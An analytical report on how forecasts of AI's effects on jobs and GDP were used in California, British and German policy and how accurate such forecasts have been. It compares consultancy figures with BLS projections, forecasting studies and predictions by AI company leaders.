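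### One to eleven million jobs in California

The Little Hoover Commission, an independent body that advises California's governor and legislature, received MGI's summary, including all three scenarios and the disclaimer, as evidence for a study of AI. In its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the commission cited MGI's figures for the United States without naming a scenario. It wrote that automation could lead to "the loss of 39 million jobs" and the displacement of about 23% of workers, which is MGI's midpoint. The commission almost certainly listed one estimate as two separate harms, since 39 million is 23% of 170 million, about the size of the American workforce.

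The commission also made its own estimate that AI could affect 1 million to 11 million Californian jobs. In a note, it cited MGI's finding that machines could completely take over less than 5% of occupations and Frey and Osborne's figure of 47% of jobs at risk. The table applies the percentages in the commission's report to the 18.8 million people then employed in the state.

| Percentage | What it originally measured | Californian jobs |
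|---|---|---|
| 5% | Occupations that machines could take over completely | 0.9 million |
| 47% | Jobs at high risk | 8.8 million |
| 60% | Occupations in which machines could do at least 30% of activities | 11.3 million |

The top of the range therefore seems to come from the 60%, which does not appear in the note. This means the range runs from a count of jobs that could disappear to a count that includes jobs that might only change. Neither percentage had a date, but when the commission published its report, its chair, Pedro Nava, said the effect on 1 million to 11 million jobs would come "between now and 2030", according to YubaNet (2018).

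The number had no visible effect on the recommendations. The commission called for an AI adviser in the governor's cabinet, a chief AI officer in each state agency, more training and better labour statistics, all of which would make as much sense if the figure were 1 million jobs instead of 11 million. The commission acknowledged that experts disagreed about the effect on jobs. It had heard from Atkinson (2018), in *Economic and Labor Force Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, and quoted his view that the country was going through a "panic cycle" about AI.

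California moved slowly. Techwire reported that when the Little Hoover Commission later reviewed the state's progress, it highlighted a network for officials interested in AI, which the Department of Technology had started in 2020. MGI had more direct influence through its staff. James Manyika, MGI's chairman and a co-author of the 2017 report, co-chaired the California Future of Work Commission with the president of a large trade union, according to the commission's *A New Social Compact for Work and Workers* (2021).

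A recent California State Senate hearing paper on AI and work cited an unemployment rate of about 6.6% among new graduates alongside McKinsey's finding that 92% of companies planned to invest more in AI. The McKinsey figure describes spending plans, so it is not evidence about what caused the unemployment.

### Britain's £232 billion

The British government repeatedly used PwC's 2017 estimate that AI could add about 10% to GDP by 2030. The UK government's *Introduction to Sector Deals* (2017) wrote that "by one estimate it will add £232 billion". Three versions then appeared on 26 April 2018, when the government announced a package of support for the AI industry:

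- The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* (2018) referred to "a potential contribution of £200bn or 10 per cent of UK GDP", with a footnote to PwC. It credited this to the AI sector, although PwC had estimated the effect of AI on the whole economy.
- The digital minister, James, in *Margot James' statement on AI Sector Deal*, wrote that AI could potentially add 10% "if adoption is widespread".
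- In a press release, the UK government (2018) promised to help the country "seize the £232 billion opportunity".

A year later, the UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* (2019) displayed the figure as "Add £232Bn to the UK economy by 2030", under a heading about potential but without the minister's condition.

The deal was worth up to £950 million from government, industry and universities. It paid for research and doctoral places and set up new bodies, including an Office for Artificial Intelligence. These measures carried out the recommendations of an independent review from October 2017, which had used a different estimate of AI's potential, £630 billion (Tennant, 2017, *AI could add £630bn to UK economy, suggests new review*). The exact size of the estimate can't have mattered much if ministers could support the same recommendations with either number, though a large number may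 have helped them argue for the money.

Neither number could show whether the deal was worth its cost, because companies would have adopted a lot of AI without it. If AI did add £232 billion a year and the deal was responsible for 1% of that, the deal would return £2.3 billion a year and pay for itself within months. At 0.01%, it would return £23 million a year and take about 41 years to pay for itself. A government choosing between programmes needs an estimate of that share, which PwC had not tried to make.

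### The promise of 175,000 jobs

The UK government commissioned Juergen Maier, then head of the engineering company Siemens in Britain, to lead the *Made Smarter Review* (2017) of digital technology in factories. GAMBICA, a trade association for makers of automation equipment, led the review's work on employment. GAMBICA's *The Made Smarter Review publishes report on maximising benefits from increasing adoption* gives the promised results as up to £455 billion for manufacturing over ten years and an estimated net gain of 175,000 jobs "throughout the economy". Digital Journal reported "at least 175,000 jobs in the industrial sector", which turned an estimate into a minimum and placed all the jobs in industry, though it kept Maier's condition that governments would have to act fast.

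The government responded with a much smaller programme than that condition implied. From 2018 it offered small manufacturers in north-west England advice, training for managers and grants of up to £20,000, and later extended this to four more regions. The programme reached 4% of small and medium-sized manufacturers in those regions, according to the official evaluation, *Made Smarter Adoption Programme Final Impact Evaluation* (Barrett, 2025), written with the research firm Ipsos.

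An earlier study found that the pilot raised participants' employment by 3.9% and turnover by 6.5%, compared with other manufacturers of similar size in the same industry and region. But companies that apply for help with new technology may already be more ambitious than their neighbours, and would probably have grown faster anyway. Barrett also compared participants with companies that had applied but dropped out early. On this more reliable comparison, the programme had no statistically significant effect on employment, turnover or productivity. Participants did adopt more technology, and gains in these measures may still come later.

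This doesn't disprove the forecast of 175,000 jobs, because the review had assumed change across all of manufacturing. But the programme was too small to come close to that number. The 2,402 companies in the evaluation would have had to add 73 jobs each, and most participants had fewer than 50 employees. The government's decision to start with a pilot and measure the results was more useful than the forecast, because it would have revealed a failure whatever the forecast had been.

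### Germany's strategy came before the forecast

BCG published its optimistic forecasts for German factories in 2015, during a debate about an existing policy. *Germany's Industry 4.0 strategy* (2016), a paper by Wolfgang Schroeder for FES London, the British office of a German political foundation, traces the political enthusiasm for the policy to an October 2013 report. By January 2015, before BCG's forecasts came out, Chancellor Angela Merkel was urging business leaders to move quickly because she feared that foreign technology companies would otherwise take over industrial production.

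Schroeder uses BCG's estimate of a 6% rise in employment over ten years to counter gloomier studies, including one that applied Frey and Osborne's method to Germany and estimated that 42% of jobs were at risk. BCG's estimate thus reassured people about the strategy but did not cause it. Employers and the metalworkers' union agreed in 2016 to update apprenticeships together, which would have been sensible whether factory employment rose or fell.

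Numbers can also change by accident. A table in Schroeder's paper puts the expected gain for mechanical engineering at €23 billion, but the text gives it as €32 billion.

### The British government in 2026

The British government has become more careful about the figures it uses. Its *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) uses an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to productivity growth. The government converts this to £55 billion to £140 billion a year by 2030. Even the top of that range is about 40% below the £232 billion the government once quoted for the same year, although the two figures measure output slightly differently.

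The document announces schemes worth more than £200 million, including £20 million for an alliance of employers, unions and training providers to protect entry-level jobs. Here too, the national total seems to have mattered less than evidence about specific problems. In the government's research, 71% of firms said a barrier to adopting AI was that they hadn't identified uses for it, and 60% cited a lack of skills. Unlike a national total, those findings suggest particular remedies, such as a library of examples or a training course.

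The government is also setting up an AI Economics Institute, led by the economist Simon Johnson, which will use data from companies to track AI's effect on jobs. If it works, ministers will depend less on forecasts.

### Companies that cut jobs too early

A company that plans its staffing around forecast savings may not achieve them. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said was reducing calls. The staff union said calls were rising. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised.

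This case is well documented because a union publicly challenged the bank. Evidence about how often such cases occur is much weaker. Forrester based its warning about untested systems on its own clients, who may not be typical. Orgvue's survey implies that about 21% of British business leaders regretted making redundancies because of AI. But Orgvue has a commercial interest because it sells software, and managers who regret redundancies have not necessarily rehired anyone.

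None of this evidence connects a particular job cut to a published forecast. Executives are more likely to rely on a supplier's promise or a consultant's proposal for their own company, and outsiders rarely see either. Published forecasts may still make these offers more believable. Executives who have read for years that machines will soon do a quarter of the work may ask for little proof when someone offers to automate that much of their company's work.

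The cheapest way for a company to act on a forecast is to stop filling vacancies. This makes sense for managers who are unsure, because a hiring freeze is easier to undo than redundancies. If the forecast is wrong, the harm falls partly on applicants who never learn why they weren't hired.

### The case for forecasts as warnings

Defenders of the forecasts argue that they can be useful without being accurate. The McKinsey Global Institute called its scenarios a guide for preparing and hoped they would prompt leaders to invest in their workforce. MIT Technology Review similarly concluded, when discussing PwC's forecast for Britain, that reputable reports can help predict general trends but that readers should not rely on them for specific numbers.

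For many decisions, this is a good argument. California needed better labour statistics whatever the right number was, and collecting them is cheap. A government can also write rules that need no forecast, such as one that automatically extends unemployment benefits when unemployment rises.

The argument fails when the cost of a policy depends on the number of people it covers. MGI estimated that 75 million to 375 million workers would have to change occupational category. Suppose 1% of them live in one country and retraining costs $10,000 each. Retraining them all would cost between $7.5 billion and $37.5 billion. If the government prepares for the larger number and the smaller one is right, it spends $30 billion on unnecessary training instead of on schools or health care. If it prepares for the smaller number and the larger one is right, three million people who need retraining don't get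 it.

The value of some policies also depends on when automation arrives. The Little Hoover Commission cited an estimate from researchers in Berkeley that driverless lorries could replace up to 294,000 long-distance drivers. The researchers suggested standards for pay and working conditions in the local driving jobs that would remain, which would help drivers even if the technology came late. A programme that started retraining long-distance drivers in 2019 would have moved people out of jobs that still exist in 2026.

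Large job-loss figures can also distract from more common problems. Annette Bernhardt, a labour researcher at Berkeley, told the commission that gradual changes in tasks and skills would probably affect more workers than large-scale automation. For example, employers might use software to make a job less skilled and pay less for it, but a forecast that counts only lost jobs would not include the workers affected.

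Governments have more often ignored the large numbers than overreacted to them. In 2017, PwC estimated that about 10 million British jobs were at high risk of automation. The government's new National Retraining Scheme began with £64 million for digital and construction training, or about £6 for each of those jobs. This was far too little if ministers believed that most of the jobs would disappear, and a token response to the forecast if they did not.

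### Whether the warnings prevented what they predicted

A forecast can turn out wrong because people acted on it. If a town builds a wall after a flood forecast, the houses stay dry and the forecast looks wrong. Some defenders of the automation forecasts might likewise argue that the predicted job losses did not happen because governments and companies acted on the warnings.

Government action is very unlikely to have prevented the displacement that was forecast. Retraining helps displaced workers find new jobs, so it could prevent a forecast of unemployment from coming true, but it doesn't stop machines from taking over the old jobs. To prevent displacement, governments would have had to slow down the technology, and Britain and Germany tried to speed it up.

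The programmes were also too small and too late to explain why tens of millions of people kept their jobs. They provided a few thousand factory grants and some doctoral places. By 2019, employment had grown in all 21 countries in the OECD's study, but Britain's factory programme was still a pilot in one region and California had barely begun.

Forecasts of economic gains, by contrast, could come true because they persuaded enough companies to invest. Margot James's condition, "if adoption is widespread", comes close to encouraging that investment. But eight years later, the UK government reported that intensive use of AI across the economy "remains some way off".

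Forecasts of job losses could also become partly true because people believe them. If young people avoid an occupation because they expect it to be automated, employers will struggle to recruit and will raise wages, and machines that were too expensive will become worth buying. The occupation would then shrink much as predicted, even if the forecaster had been wrong about how soon machines could do the work more cheaply.

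## Accuracy compared with official projections and other forecasters

US government statisticians have predicted total employment much more accurately than Forrester or Gartner, but they have been only slightly better than a simple baseline at predicting which occupations would grow or shrink. Forecasters who state probabilities make their mistakes easier to see, but they too have underestimated progress in AI.

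### How the official projections work

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes ten-year projections every year for about 800 occupations in about 300 industries. It first projects the labour force and the whole economy, then employment in each industry, and finally each occupation's share of the jobs in each industry. For example, if it expects an industry to grow from 100,000 jobs to 110,000 and the share of secretaries to fall from 5% to 4%, it projects that the number of secretaries in that industry will fall from 5,000 to 4,400.

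BLS does not try to predict recessions, and it assumes full employment in the final year. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* describes BLS's results as what would happen under its assumptions, not as a forecast. MGI made much the same disclaimer about its scenarios, but BLS, unlike MGI, later compares its numbers with what happened.

### What the evaluations found

BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, from April 2026, covers the decade to 2024. BLS had expected employment to grow by 6.5%, but it grew by 12.9%. BLS attributes the gap to the recoveries from the Great Recession and the pandemic. In an earlier evaluation, BLS found that it had expected too much growth between 2008 and 2018, because it made the projections during a recession that was followed by an unusually slow recovery. For 2012 to 2022, it found that it had expected slightly too little.

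| Period | Projected growth | Actual growth | Skill against "no change" | Skill against "same job mix" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–18 | 10.1% | 6.7% | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| 2012–22 | 10.8% | 13.2% | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| 2014–24 | 6.5% | 12.9% | 0.50 | 0.07 |

The first skill score is for total employment. Forrester's forecast for 2025, treated as a forecast of total employment, scored −0.65 over almost the same decade as the last row. BLS was clearly more accurate, probably because it started from population and economic growth rather than because it understood technology better. Forrester's forecast of jobs lost and created by automation mostly left those factors out.

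The second skill score is a better test of whether BLS foresaw technological change. Its baseline assumes that every occupation keeps its share of total employment. Between 2014 and 2024, those shares moved by a combined 21.1 percentage points, which is the baseline's error. BLS's projections missed by a combined 19.6 points, so its research on individual occupations reduced the error by only 7%.

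BLS projections were more accurate for some of the types of work that automation forecasters discuss most. The table compares the BLS error for four large groups with the actual change in each group's share of employment.

| Occupational group | Change in share, points | BLS's error, points | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Office and administrative support | 2.07 | 1.44 | 0.30 |
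| Sales | 1.69 | 1.55 | 0.08 |
| Transport and moving goods | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.50 |

BLS also correctly projected whether an occupational group would grow or decline 86% of the time. Predicting growth for every group would have been right 82% of the time, because 18 of the 22 major groups grew. BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* puts the figure for industries at 69%. BLS was wrong about the direction of five sectors. It expected manufacturing, utilities, information and the federal government to shrink, and mining to grow. Predicting growth for every sector would have avoided four of these five errors.

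Among the industries most affected by machines, BLS missed by the most jobs in transport and warehousing. It projected 4.8 million jobs there for 2024, but the actual number was 6.7 million. Extending the previous ten years' trend would have given 4.6 million, which is slightly less accurate.

These figures suggest that BLS projects too little change within the labour market. *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2025) found that BLS often gets the direction of change right but has underestimated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. For example, BLS projected that the number of data scientists would grow by 23%, but it grew by 553%.

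The record has gaps. According to BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation*, the bureau did not evaluate its projections for 2010 to 2020 because of the pandemic. That choice is understandable, but the pandemic also affected the people who relied on those projections.

### How BLS treats AI

BLS treats AI like any other technology. It assumes technology will progress about as fast as in the past, and adjusts an occupation's projection only when it finds convincing evidence of a change. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) describes two earlier decisions that show the benefit and the drawback of this approach.

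In the 2010s, many people expected driverless lorries to replace drivers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) judged that regulation and safety concerns would delay these lorries, so it did not adjust its employment projections for them. The number of heavy lorry drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) underestimated the decline in film processing jobs. In 2004, when digital cameras were already replacing film, it projected that the number of photographic process workers would fall by 23.6% in ten years. The number fell by 67%, from 86,300 to 28,800. BLS was right about the direction and had a good reason for its projection, but it predicted only about a third of the decline.

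Machovec and colleagues acknowledge that BLS methods "are not designed to capture extremely rapid technological change". If AI spreads through offices as quickly as digital cameras spread among photographers, BLS will probably underestimate job losses again.

BLS's latest *Employment Projections* (2026) show only modest effects. BLS expects total employment to grow by 3.5% between 2025 and 2035, from 170.3 million to 176.2 million. It expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs, or 4.0%, partly because of AI, and sales occupations to shrink by 1.4%. But it expects computer and mathematical occupations to grow by 7.3%, because companies will need people to build and run AI systems. MGI rates software development as highly automatable, but cheaper software could raise demand for developers.

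Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026) reports that employment in 18 of the occupations BLS has flagged, which account for about 10 million jobs, fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. Customer service representatives lost the most jobs. The difference is in the expected direction, but it covers only one year and does not show how much of the decline AI caused.

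In August 2026, BLS also began sorting occupations into four levels of exposure to AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combine three academic measures of what AI could do with two measures, from Anthropic and Microsoft, of what people use it for. The academic measures assume AI no more capable than that of mid-2023, so the categories may be out of date for occupations that newer systems have started to affect.

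### What studies of old technology forecasts found

Researchers have also scored hundreds of older forecasts about technology in general. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine possible influences on accuracy, including the forecaster's method, the kind of technology and the type of publication. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts based on numerical data were more accurate than those based on judgement, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones.

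Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if its predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast horizon. A forecast made in 2016 for 2026 would succeed if the event happened between 2023 and 2029. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that, by this rule, about 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were successful, compared with only 14% of longer ones.

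Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. Automation forecasters likewise erred in both directions, expecting driverless vehicles too early and fluent language software too late.

Carie Mullins, one of the researchers, extended the work for the US Department of Defense in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. The team confirmed that forecasts based on numerical trends and those with short horizons were more accurate. Forecasts made by six of the eight methods beat a theoretical random guess.

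Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, looked at forecasts of ten years or more on wider subjects, including population, energy and the economy. Her team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and verified 435. Trend analysis again beat expert opinion, and forecasts about the economy were the least accurate. Beyond ten years, accuracy stopped falling measurably as the forecast horizon increased.

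Kott and Perconti reached a much more favorable result. They took 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score each forecast's accuracy from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for information technology such as sensors and communications, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection.

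The gap between 0.76 and 14% is probably due mainly to the scoring rules, since forecasters of military technology are unlikely to be five times as good as everyone else. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if a tested system existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even if hardly anyone used it. They also counted an early arrival as a success, whereas Fye and colleagues could count it as a failure. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, a few experimental taxis might have been enough for a forecast of self-driving cars by 2020 to pass, but a forecast of taxi drivers' jobs needs a much stricter rule.

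Kott and Perconti also reworded the forecasts before their scientists judged them, removing caveats and leaving out vague statements. They did not count the technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict, which they consider a serious limitation. An employer with an accurate forecast about robots would still be unprepared for chatbots if the forecast omitted them.

### Why vague forecasts distort the hit rates

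Only clear forecasts can be scored, so hit rates describe an unusually careful group of forecasters. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives examples of forecasts that are too vague to judge. One from 1964 said that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but readers would disagree about whether a chess computer meets that description.

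Muehlhauser, whose employer had paid for Mullins's second study, concluded that it was hard to learn much from any of this research. Most old forecasts include no probabilities, so readers cannot tell whether a mistaken forecast was made confidently or was just a guess. Few can be compared with a simple rival forecast. Muehlhauser found the studies' baseline of random guesses unconvincing. His objection is reasonable, because a forecaster can appear accurate by predicting only easy things. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) reported that a panel judged fewer than half of 100 innovations forecast in 1967 to be good and timely, but that figure means little without knowing how hard they were to predict.

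For consultancy forecasts, the ranking of methods is more useful than the hit rates. BCG's forecast of robot numbers used costs and rates of adoption, and it was much more accurate than the World Economic Forum's surveys of how much work machines would do. This matches the finding that forecasts based on data are more accurate than those based on opinion, although two examples cannot confirm it. The poor record of economic forecasts is also relevant, since most consultancies turn a judgement about technology into a number of jobs or dollars. The hit rates don't apply to these forecasts because they mostly measure whether an event happened near a predicted date, not the size of an error, and a forecast of 10 million lost jobs can be wrong by 5% or by 500%.

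### Forecasters who state probabilities

A single event can't prove a 20% forecast wrong, but over many such forecasts, about a fifth of the events should happen. Researchers often measure accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. A 20% forecast scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does.

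The best evidence on such forecasts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Muehlhauser explains that Tetlock's study of political and economic experts included questions up to 25 years ahead, but that the 2005 results mostly covered five years or less. Accuracy fell towards chance at the longer horizons, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected. Most questions in Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project ran for only one to six months, so its best participants, the "superforecasters", showed their skill over much shorter periods than most automation forecasts cover.

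In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, which gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84, both very poor. One question is not a fair test of anyone, but these forecasters made the same kind of mistake as MGI made about language in 2017.

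The institute also repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts. In 2025, its median expert expected generative AI to assist with about 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. This forecast cannot be checked until 2030, and it concerns the use of AI, not job losses. On public platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can make a forecast and change it as news arrives, so forecasts there can be revised faster than those in annual reports. But a platform can score a question about jobs only if the person who wrote the question has specified which statistic will settle it.

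### Predictions by AI company leaders

The heads of technology companies know about unreleased products, but they also have products to sell. Their predictions get as much attention as the consultancies' reports, though they usually explain less about how they arrived at their figures.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. The US unemployment rate was 3.9% in October 2026, and reaching 10% would take roughly 10 million more unemployed people. Amodei said only that this "could" happen, but his unemployment figure can be checked against monthly data. No official statistic counts entry-level white-collar jobs.

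Arvind Krishna, chief executive of IBM, made a narrower prediction in May 2023, about jobs that his own company could count. He told Bloomberg that he could easily see AI and automation replacing 30% of IBM's roughly 26,000 back-office jobs over five years, or about 7,800. Two years later, he told the Wall Street Journal that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources, while IBM's total employment had risen. At an even pace, AI and automation would have replaced about 3,100 jobs by then. The comparison is incomplete because the later figure covers only human resources, not IBM's other back-office departments, and the prediction runs until 2028.

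In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a leading AI researcher who then worked part-time at Google, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. He was right about the technology, but the number of American radiologists kept growing, so a hospital that had followed his advice would have been short of staff.

### What each source offers

| Source | Detail by occupation | Probabilities | Checks its own errors | Revisions |
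|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLS | About 800 occupations | No | Regularly, with gaps | Every year |
| Consultancies and analyst firms | Varies, sometimes hundreds | Rarely | Rarely | Irregular |
| World Economic Forum | Many occupations | No | In part | Every two or three years |
| Forecasting panels and platforms | Little | Yes | Yes, once questions are settled | Several times a year or continuous |
| AI company leaders | Almost none | Rarely | Rarely | Irregular |

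BLS projections are the most useful source for a student choosing an occupation, as long as the student treats the projected changes as too small. A forecasting panel is more useful for judging how likely a sudden change is, because BLS gives a single number and assumes that technology will keep changing at its past pace. Academic work, such as Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on output or the German public model of factory jobs, offers a more direct check on consultancy forecasts because it addresses the same question.

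Most of the other comparisons are unfair. BLS reports that it knows of no comparable occupational projections independent of its own, so it can only compare its accuracy with that of simple baselines. It also projects total employment, which reflects all influences, while Forrester's latest forecast counts jobs lost to automation without offsetting them against new jobs. Forrester's 10.4 million lost jobs by 2030 and BLS's gain of 5.9 million by 2035 could both be right if other changes added 16.3 million jobs, close to the whole increase in US employment between 2015 and 2025.

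There are no official estimates of technical potential. The exposure categories come closest, but they only rank occupations, so they can't show whether machines could do 57% of American work or 30%.

Forecasts could be compared fairly for office and administrative work, which BLS, the World Economic Forum and MGI all expect to shrink. BLS has published a projection for 2035 and will count the jobs every year until then. A consultancy that expects a faster decline could publish its own projection for the same occupations and year.
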